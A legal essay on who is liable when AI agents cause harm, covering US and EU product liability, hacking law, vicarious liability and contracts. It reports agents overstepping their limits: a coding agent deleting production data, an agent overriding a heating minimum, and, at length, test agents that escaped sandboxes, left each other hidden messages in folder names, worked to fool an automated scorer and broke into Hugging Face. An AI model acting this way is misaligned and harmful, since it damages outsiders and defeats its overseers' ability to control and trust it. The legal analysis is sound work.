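American law recognizes a manufacturing defect when one item departs from its design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. This seldom helps a claimant against an AI model, since every copy is identical, so most claims would allege a defective design. Many states require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, while in others the test is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Nobody can identify which numbers inside a neural network should have been different. A claimant can much more easily argue that the software around the model should have stopped before an irreversible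 deletion. But courts decide whether an alternative was reasonable by weighing its disadvantages against its benefits, much as in negligence, so a company that took every sensible precaution may win here too.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. Developers already warn users that agents make mistakes, so the claimant must show that a more specific warning was needed and that somebody would have acted on it. The warning would have gone to PocketOS, and the rental firms could not have acted on it.

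All this assumes that software is a product. An influential 1998 summary of American law defines products as tangible goods, plus other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have often treated software as a service instead. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the mother of a teenager who had killed himself to proceed with product claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The judge accepted that the app was a product where the complaint concerned its design, but not where it concerned the ideas in its messages. This early trial court ruling does not bind other courts. The distinction should still help people harmed by agents, because they mostly complain about what the software did, not what it expressed.

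The rule on financial loss applies here too. Even if a rental firm met every other requirement, it could not recover much from a manufacturer unless property had been damaged.

Another kind of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The activity must pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and it must not be in common use. An agent used by millions of office workers doesn't qualify because its use is common, and it usually poses too little risk of physical harm as well. Using an agent to run a chemical plant might meet both conditions.

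### The European rules from December 2026

European legislators have settled some questions that American courts still dispute. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. Member states must write its rules into their own law, and the rules cover products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 (the original text said December 9, but was corrected in May 2026). An agent that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the older rules, though a new model released later would presumably count as a new product.

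The European Union says in the preamble that software is treated the same whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product can be liable for the result.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm, a rule that seems to fit AI agents. An otherwise unsafe product is still defective even if it carries warnings. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. This defense may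 be important for AI developers, who can argue that no available test would have revealed the fault.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets help with each of the difficult parts:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
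- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically goes with such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

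The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions with evidence of its own. It cannot contract out of its liability to the injured person.

These rules are generous for the people and losses they cover, but they cover few of the losses that agents have caused so far. Only a human being can be the injured person, so a company that loses its data has no claim. The rules cover death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They exclude property used only for work, and data used for work even in part. If an agent ruined a freelance photographer's laptop, which she also used at home, she could claim for the laptop but not for her clients' pictures on it. She could also claim for her family photographs, unless she had a backup and could restore them at no cost. Privacy violations and purely financial losses are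 not enough by themselves for a claim, although other laws may cover them.

So the directive would not have helped PocketOS or the rental firms, even if they had been in Europe. A sole trader who rented out three cars would also have no claim under it for lost reservation data, because she used the data for business, even though she is a human claimant. Nor would it have covered Geoffrey Fowler's unwanted eggs, which were a purely financial loss. But if a commercial agent deleted someone's private inbox, that person would have a good claim for the cost of recovering the messages.

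The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to address some of these gaps. It would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault, including claims by companies. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. A European business harmed by a stranger's agent therefore depends on national tort law, and the treatment of financial loss varies widely between countries.

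### Wrongs that nobody intended

Claims for intentional wrongs often avoid the rule on financial loss. A victim of fraud can recover the money she was tricked out of even if none of her property was damaged. But she must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant her to rely on it.

Hacking law also requires intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorization. A victim can also sue under it, typically if she lost at least $5,000 within a year. One of its offenses covers damage caused recklessly, but the unauthorized access must still be intentional.

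In the Singapore group's example, Alice's AI assistant broke into a cloud provider's servers while trying to book her a class. A human assistant who did that would have committed a crime. Alice intended to book a class, and the developer intended to sell a useful model. Either may have been careless, but carelessness is not an intention to break in. A court cannot convict the agent, whatever was going on inside the model, because the agent is not a person.

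Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions may work in a civil suit if the break-in was foreseeable. It is harder to apply in criminal trials. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his acts. The court held that such an instruction could relieve the prosecution of its burden of proving intent. If American courts may not presume that a defendant who committed the act himself had a guilty mind, they are unlikely to presume that Alice had one based on something her software did.

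Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned in October 2026 that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the remark from a Bloomberg article. The Trump administration was then promoting lawsuits as an alternative to new AI rules, and Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Knowingly making a false report to the police is generally an offense, but if no human wanted the tip sent, it is hard to find anyone with the knowledge that the offense requires.

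Weil's warning is persuasive for crimes and for civil claims that require intention. It doesn't apply to every lawsuit, since someone physically injured by an agent can still sue a careless operator. But many harms done by agents are financial. Negligence claims for those harms usually fail because the loss is financial, and fraud or hacking claims, which do cover financial loss, fail because the required intention is missing. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would hold developers liable in some of these cases, but the bills are not yet law.

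### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The case is American judges' first chance to apply the hacking statute to an AI agent. A trial court issued a preliminary injunction (an order that applies while a case is pending) against Perplexity.

According to a report carried by Stockopedia, one judge at the appeal hearing in June 2026 suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did not need to answer that question, because it lifted the injunction on August 4 on the ground that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

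The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read this to mean a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." On this reading, the user accessed Amazon by means of the assistant. The judges reached the same result under California's hacking statute. They also relied on the principle that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor, because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

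This reasoning works well enough when a user sends an assistant to Amazon, because she intends to visit Amazon. Applying it to Alice would create the gap that worries Weil. Her assistant would be a tool, its developer might not be the one who accessed the servers, and Alice, who supposedly did, had no idea. But the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much the software company does to help its users. He thinks the company itself becomes the one acting at some point, which nobody has yet defined.

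Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the same week, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate the conditions its customers have agreed to.

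The change of approach makes sense because a claim for breach of contract does not require a guilty mind. The Ninth Circuit had said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms most clearly bind Amazon's customers, and retailers have little desire to sue their customers. A victim like Alice's cloud provider may have no contract with the person whose agent broke in.

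### Who was in control when it went wrong?

In a June 2026 paper, Yao tries to adapt existing tort law to agents by asking how the person and the system were working together when the harm happened. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction.

In pure tool use, the person controls every step, as with a calculator or a search engine, and ordinary product liability applies. In collaborative planning, the person and the agent share the work, often with the person setting a goal and the agent choosing the means. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The roles can also be reversed, as when lawyers filed a court brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the agent does something the user could not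 reasonably be said to have endorsed, as when a companion chatbot gradually moves toward encouraging self-harm.

The rule for each type comes from cases about people. An agent that chooses its own means resembles an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao would therefore place responsibility on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without confirmation, rather than on Heyneman. A professional who follows a system's advice has to check it, but responsibility shifts to the developer if the system concealed its uncertainty. An agent that drifts resembles an employee who abandons her work for private business, for which her employer is not liable. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

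The analogies give a better reason why the user might escape liability than why the developer should pay. When a client is not liable for a contractor's actions, the victim can still sue the contractor, and an employee who causes harm while on her own business is liable for it herself. A victim cannot sue an AI agent. Yao would hold the developer liable instead, comparing it to a firm that gives a contractor dangerous tools and no restraints. That may be good policy, but it does not follow from the cases about contractors and employees.

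Yao would have courts use the agent's log to answer four questions that determine which type a harmful step belongs to. Based on the published account, the PocketOS log would support roughly the following answers.

| Question | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Did a human set an overall goal? | Yes, a routine task in the test system |
| Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful one? | Yes: the agent deleted the volume to fix a login problem that was blocking the task |
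| Was the step within the agent's declared role and permissions? | Doubtful: the credential worked, but PocketOS had created it for managing web domains |
| Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes, it deleted production data that other businesses relied on |

This makes the deletion a case of collaborative planning, in which the agent used an unauthorized means to reach an authorized goal. Yet Yao also says drift includes an agent making unvetted tool calls without checking with the user, as the PocketOS agent did. The classification matters because drift leads to strict liability, while the contractor analogy leaves room to argue about fault. Yao's four questions are the more precise test and should probably prevail, since otherwise almost every bad surprise would count as drift.

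Under Yao's proposed standard of care, an agent must describe any high-risk action and get approval before taking it, show how uncertain its advice is, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. The first requirement would have saved the database. But Cursor could have imposed it before the agent sent the command, and Railway could have done so before carrying the command out, and Yao's framework has no formula for dividing the loss between them. PocketOS might also bear a share for leaving a powerful credential in a file the agent could read.

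Crane's headline added that the agent had "confessed in writing." A court would learn more from the recorded commands, which show what happened, than from the model's later explanation, which may be wrong. Yao's reliance on logs is therefore sensible, as is the suggestion that a court should draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging and kept poor records.

The rental firms lost only bookings, and Yao's framework does not change the rule on financial loss. In most American courts they would probably recover nothing in tort from Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, even with perfect logs and full agreement about fault.

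## Who answers for the agent's conduct?

A victim with a more ordinary loss than the car rental firms', such as a flooded house, has the different problem of working out which of several companies owes her money.

Suppose a property manager runs an AI agent that answers tenants' requests and can adjust the heating. A tenant who is going away for the winter asks it to lower her bill. The agent turns off the heating on her whole floor, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins a $40,000 piano in the house next door. The tenant is the user, the property manager is the operator, and another company, the developer, trained the model. The neighbor who owns the piano has no contract with any of them.

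### Operator, developer or user?

A court would start with what each of them did. The tenant made an ordinary request and had no reason to expect a burst pipe, so she is the least likely to pay. The property manager connected the agent to the heating, and if the manager set no minimum temperature, the neighbor has a good claim that the manager was careless. The developer trained a model for general use and may have known nothing about the building. To win against the developer, the neighbor would have to prove a fault in the model, which is as hard as it would be for the rental firms suing Anthropic.

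The operator is therefore often the easiest party to sue, but liability depends on who controlled whatever went wrong. If the developer had sold a finished heating agent with the permissions already set, the neighbor would do better to sue the developer. If the tenant had told the agent to turn everything off and ignored its warning about the pipes, she might owe damages too.

The neighbor can sue more than one of them. Some American states let a victim collect her whole financial loss from any one of several careless defendants, who must then recover the others' shares from them. In other states each defendant owes only its own percentage, so if the operator is bankrupt, the victim may not be fully compensated even if the developer could pay the rest.

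Now suppose the property manager was careful. It set a minimum temperature of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and tested the agent for months without trouble, but the agent found a maintenance menu and used it to override the minimum. The neighbor cannot show that the property manager was careless, though she would not have to if a human caretaker had overridden the minimum.

### The employee on a frolic of his own

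Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself took every care. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work and controls how employees do it. The employer can also usually afford to pay, while an employee often can't.

Judges still trace the doctrine's limit to the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834). A servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in a street where, according to the master, the cart had no reason to be. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had taken a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own."

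Disobedience alone does not make an act a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. His employer had expressly forbidden drivers to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was trying to win passengers for the company. By contrast, the employee in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020) resented a disciplinary warning and published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, which the supermarket had given him to send to its auditors. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

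Some American courts give less weight to the employee's purpose and ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the business. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some valves on the drydock holding the ship and flooded the dock. His act did not serve the Coast Guard, but the government had to pay because damage by sailors coming and going was a foreseeable result of keeping a crew there.

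An AI agent that overrides a thermostat to lower a bill resembles the bus driver, because it uses a forbidden means to do the job its operator gave it. It has no grudge against the property manager and no hours off duty, so the facts that usually put an employee outside the limit will seldom arise. Yao likens a drifting agent to an employee outside the limit, but in most reported incidents it is hard to identify any private business the agent was pursuing.

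Liability is harder to decide when an agent is hijacked. If a thief hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them, it is working for the thief, much like a caretaker who has taken a bribe. A court that looks only at purpose might not hold the operator liable, but one that follows *Bushey* might, since hidden instructions are a well-known risk of letting an agent read strangers' email.

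A more basic obstacle is that vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit a wrong because it has no legal duties. If courts keep treating agents as tools, the careful property manager owes the neighbor nothing, just as a careful driver usually owes nothing when her brakes fail without warning. Treating the agent as a tool hurts an operator that wants to get out of a purchase under contract law, but it helps in tort, where the operator is then liable only for its own carelessness.

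Courts could extend vicarious liability to AI agents by analogy. A good reason to do so is Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a person with software. But the extension would change the law, and judges may prefer to leave that to legislatures.

They would also have to decide who counts as the employer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbor board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The firm told the driver which cargo to move but had no say in how he worked the crane. The House of Lords held the board liable, even though the hire contract described the driver as the firm's employee. An operator tells an AI agent what to do, while the developer's training determines much of how the agent does it. This comparison favors holding the developer liable, but it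 is incomplete because the operator also chooses the agent's tools, writes its standing instructions and can shut it off.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's software

Companies have already tried to avoid responsibility for what their software does. The best-known attempt is in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

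After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. This was wrong. According to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

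Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission." Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

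The decision binds no other court, and it is narrower than its reputation suggests. Rivers found Air Canada liable for its own carelessness because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because the case fell under the exception for careless false information. The neighbor with the ruined piano could cite the case against a property manager who blamed the agent, but not if the manager had been careful.

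In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software supplier Workday for discrimination in a federal court in California. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday responded that the responsibility lay with its customers, because they decide whom to hire.

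In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. American discrimination statutes apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. Lin held that Workday itself, rather than its software, could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She distinguished Workday's product from a program that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria, and remarked that treating software decisions differently from human ones could "gut" the discrimination laws. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, but she had not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

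The ruling matters to suppliers of AI agents because an agent that chooses for its operator does more than a spreadsheet does. But the ruling rests on statutes that mention agents. A victim who sues for negligence cannot rely on that wording and must still show that the supplier was careless.

### What California's section 1714.46 takes away

California has banned the defense that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It rules out the argument that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

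The ban matters because tort law sometimes excuses a careless person when someone else's deliberate act led from the carelessness to the harm. A homeowner who leaves a ladder outside may escape liability if a burglar uses it to break in next door, because the burglar made his own choice. Without section 1714.46, a property manager that set no minimum temperature might argue that its agent, like the burglar, made its own choice.

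The section applies to developers, operators and users alike, so it doesn't settle which of them is liable. It also doesn't create a new right to sue. The neighbor must still prove her claim, and the legislature preserved other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The property manager could argue that the pipe was already cracked, that the developer was more to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen an agent finding the maintenance menu.

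The statute bars a defendant from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but the defendant may still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do what it did. Much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same, so judges will have to decide how much of it a jury may hear. The section will probably help plaintiffs most against careless companies that want to blame the agent, because a company that took reasonable care has little need of the forbidden defense.

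### How contracts move the loss afterwards

Suppose the neighbor wins $40,000 from the property manager, which believes that the model was at fault and tries to recover the money from the developer. Their contract probably caps the developer's liability. Software contracts commonly set the cap at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the property manager pays $500 a month, it can recover at most $6,000 and bears at least $34,000 itself. If the architecture studio that lost $19,000 on surplus workstations pays $200 a month, it can recover at most $2,400.

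Many contracts also exclude categories of loss such as lost profits and lost data. These are the main losses when a coding agent deletes a database, so a customer like PocketOS may recover nothing for them even if they fall below the cap.

The neighbor never agreed to the cap, so can sue the developer for the full amount. But the contract may contain an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's liability. If the property manager promised to indemnify the developer against claims arising from its use of the agent, the developer can pay the neighbor $40,000 and claim that amount from the property manager. Suppliers often give indemnities too, but usually against claims that their software infringes someone's copyright or patent, which would not cover a burst pipe.

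The operator can therefore end up with most of the loss, whichever company the neighbor sues. But if the property manager is insolvent and can't honor its indemnity, the developer bears the loss.

Courts refuse to enforce some contract clauses that cap damages. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. Suppliers seldom willfully cause the harm their AI agents do, so courts will usually enforce a cap between two businesses. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap, but small customers generally accept the supplier's terms by clicking a button.

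### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, deployed the agents and set their tasks, so it was the developer, operator and user, and had no customer to blame. The incident is therefore a good test of whether the law will hold a company responsible for what its agents do.

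OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In a technical report, OpenAI explains that it had turned off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet. They could download software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory.

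The first warning signs had appeared in May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on the server, starting with a request for a missing file. By May 26 some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On June 26 agents obtained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The server failed on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

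The next day, agents began leaving messages in the names of folders. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts and messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

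Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they had figured out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built a check on how agents obtained their answers.

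On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. On July 11 another agent uploaded a file that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials. By the time the attack ended on July 13, agents had run code on 41 of the company's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. California says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

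OpenAI did not know any of this while it was happening. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how it found out. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI. On July 19 OpenAI discovered the break-in on its own Artifactory server. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that its own agents were the attackers.

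In its report, OpenAI emphasizes that it detected the suspicious internal activity itself and then informed Hugging Face. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. On either account, OpenAI connected the activity to the attack about a week after the attack had ended.

If the 700 attackers had been employees, a court would have had to decide whether they were on a frolic of their own. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, which is a reason to hold OpenAI liable. But they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and some recognized before joining the attack that it was outside their assigned task. An employee who burgles another company to cheat in her employer's exam is not obviously doing her employer's work. The case for liability is clearer under *Bushey*, because an attack on an outsider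 is a characteristic risk of testing hacking skills with the safety filters off.

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Hugging Face has not sued. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, for what he called "structural reasons." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports CNBC's assessment that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue AI systems.

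LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge business practices that are unfair or that break another law. For the other law, LASST relies on the state's computer crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system to be accessed. LASST also argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to make outsiders suffer the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

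LASST will find it hardest to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly." Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not prove that any person knew about the break-in. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." The warnings in May and June, and the decision to resume testing on July 7, support the allegation of willful blindness. OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on July 16 is evidence that it did not actually know.

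LASST also quotes the agents' reasoning, in which one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking." This would be powerful evidence if a human employee had written it. In agency law, a principal generally counts as knowing whatever its agent knows about the work. But that rule applies to agents who are persons, and it has an exception for agents acting against the principal's interests. OpenAI could invoke the exception by pointing out that the agents were trying to deceive it.

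The Ninth Circuit ruled that Perplexity's assistant was its customer's tool. That ruling is of limited help to OpenAI, because OpenAI's agents were not acting for a customer. If they are also tools, then only OpenAI could be the party that accessed Hugging Face, though LASST would still have to prove knowledge.

LASST must also show that it has itself lost money or property. It alleges that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, other organizations and the public about the attack instead of working on other projects. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association, which had diverted staff time to counter a policy of the insurer Aetna. OpenAI may reply that briefings about AI incidents are LASST's ordinary work.

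LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computer systems without authorization, directly or through its agents, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. It also wants its legal fees, but not damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not offer to private plaintiffs. OpenAI called the attack "a serious incident" and pointed to the steps it had taken since, but described the lawsuit as "completely without merit."

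In November 2026 four nonprofits, with Whitmer among their lawyers, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI under the same statute. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents as proof that the companies cannot control their agents.

### California's lawsuit

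California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

One of the state's grounds is the Unfair Competition Law, under which California alleges that OpenAI misled its users and the public by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers interference with rights shared by a whole community, as when someone blocks a road or pollutes a river. California argues that experiments like OpenAI's endanger everyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

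These arguments avoid much of LASST's difficulty. To show that OpenAI misled the public, the state has to prove that the company's statements were likely to deceive people, not that anyone there knew about the break-in. For the nuisance claim, the state can rely on what OpenAI knew about its models and sandboxes before July. The nuisance theory is less certain. California courts have applied it to lead paint in homes, where companies had promoted a product they knew to be hazardous, but courts elsewhere have resisted using it against makers of lawful products. OpenAI can also argue that there is no continuing nuisance to stop because it has since changed its testing.

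California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by responding to subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and information that was already public. No court has confirmed these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face attack and the missed warnings, but says the agents' actions were an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test.

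OpenAI publicly responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab faces, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. This is a weak legal defense, because showing that competitors also cause a nuisance does not excuse a company from causing one, though it may be a fair complaint about the attorney general's priorities.

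No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable in either case.

### Whose conduct would the remedies change?

Neither LASST nor California seeks damages for Hugging Face. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, because the computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer system claim the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in. The remedies the two plaintiffs want would put pressure on different people at OpenAI.

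| Remedy | Plaintiff | Who would have to act differently |
|---|---|---|
| Order not to access other people's systems knowingly, directly or through agents | LASST | Staff who decide whether a hacking test may start or continue |
| Order to stop unlawful business practices | California | The same staff, and those who describe OpenAI's safeguards to the public |
| Order to abate the nuisance | California | Engineers who build and monitor the sandboxes |
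| Civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant | California | Executives, if the total is large enough to matter |
| Restitution and surrender of profits | California | Executives, if the violations earned the company money |

The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each misleading statement once for every person who received it, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, in a case where the court counted individual communications.

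LASST's proposed order would forbid OpenAI to access other companies' systems "knowingly," but OpenAI's staff apparently did not know about the attack until it was over. The same order might therefore not have made OpenAI liable for contempt in July. It could still have mattered on June 27, when the staff on call knew that agents were misusing the server and let the test continue, because ignoring such an alert is much riskier for a company under a court order. American judges are also reluctant to issue orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law, so LASST may need to ask for something more specific, such as a rule that a test must stop when agents leave their sandbox.

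California's abatement request could go further, because a court can require specific precautions. OpenAI has promised some of them, including tighter network isolation, monitoring of agents' written reasoning and changes to how it trains its models. An order would let a judge enforce those promises if OpenAI later found them too slow or too expensive.

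## Do sanctions that deter an employee also deter an AI agent?

If 700 OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have dismissed them, prosecutors could have charged them, and other employers would have been slow to hire them. Some would probably have refused to take part for those reasons alone. The remedies that California and LASST want would apply to OpenAI and take nothing from the agents that carried out the attack. Whether that matters depends on how sanctions prevent harm and whether they can work the same way on an AI agent.

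### How a threat changes a decision

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Becker (1974) treats an offense as a choice like any other. A person commits it if she expects to do better that way than by spending her time and money on something else. In his account, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, not in their motives.

Suppose the offense would bring her a gain *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p*, and the punishment is as bad for her as losing a sum of money *f*. If *U* stands for how much she values a given amount of money, the value she expects from the offense is:

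$$p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

Someone who is neutral about risk, and whose alternative is to do nothing, refrains when *p* times *f* is greater than *Y*. If the gain *Y* is $10,000 and the chance of conviction *p* is one in five, the punishment *f* has to cost her more than $50,000.

Becker puts a monetary cost on prison sentences as well as fines. For a prison sentence, he adds up the earnings the prisoner loses and the value she places on her freedom and on the things she can't buy or do in prison. The same sentence therefore generally costs more for someone who could have earned more outside.

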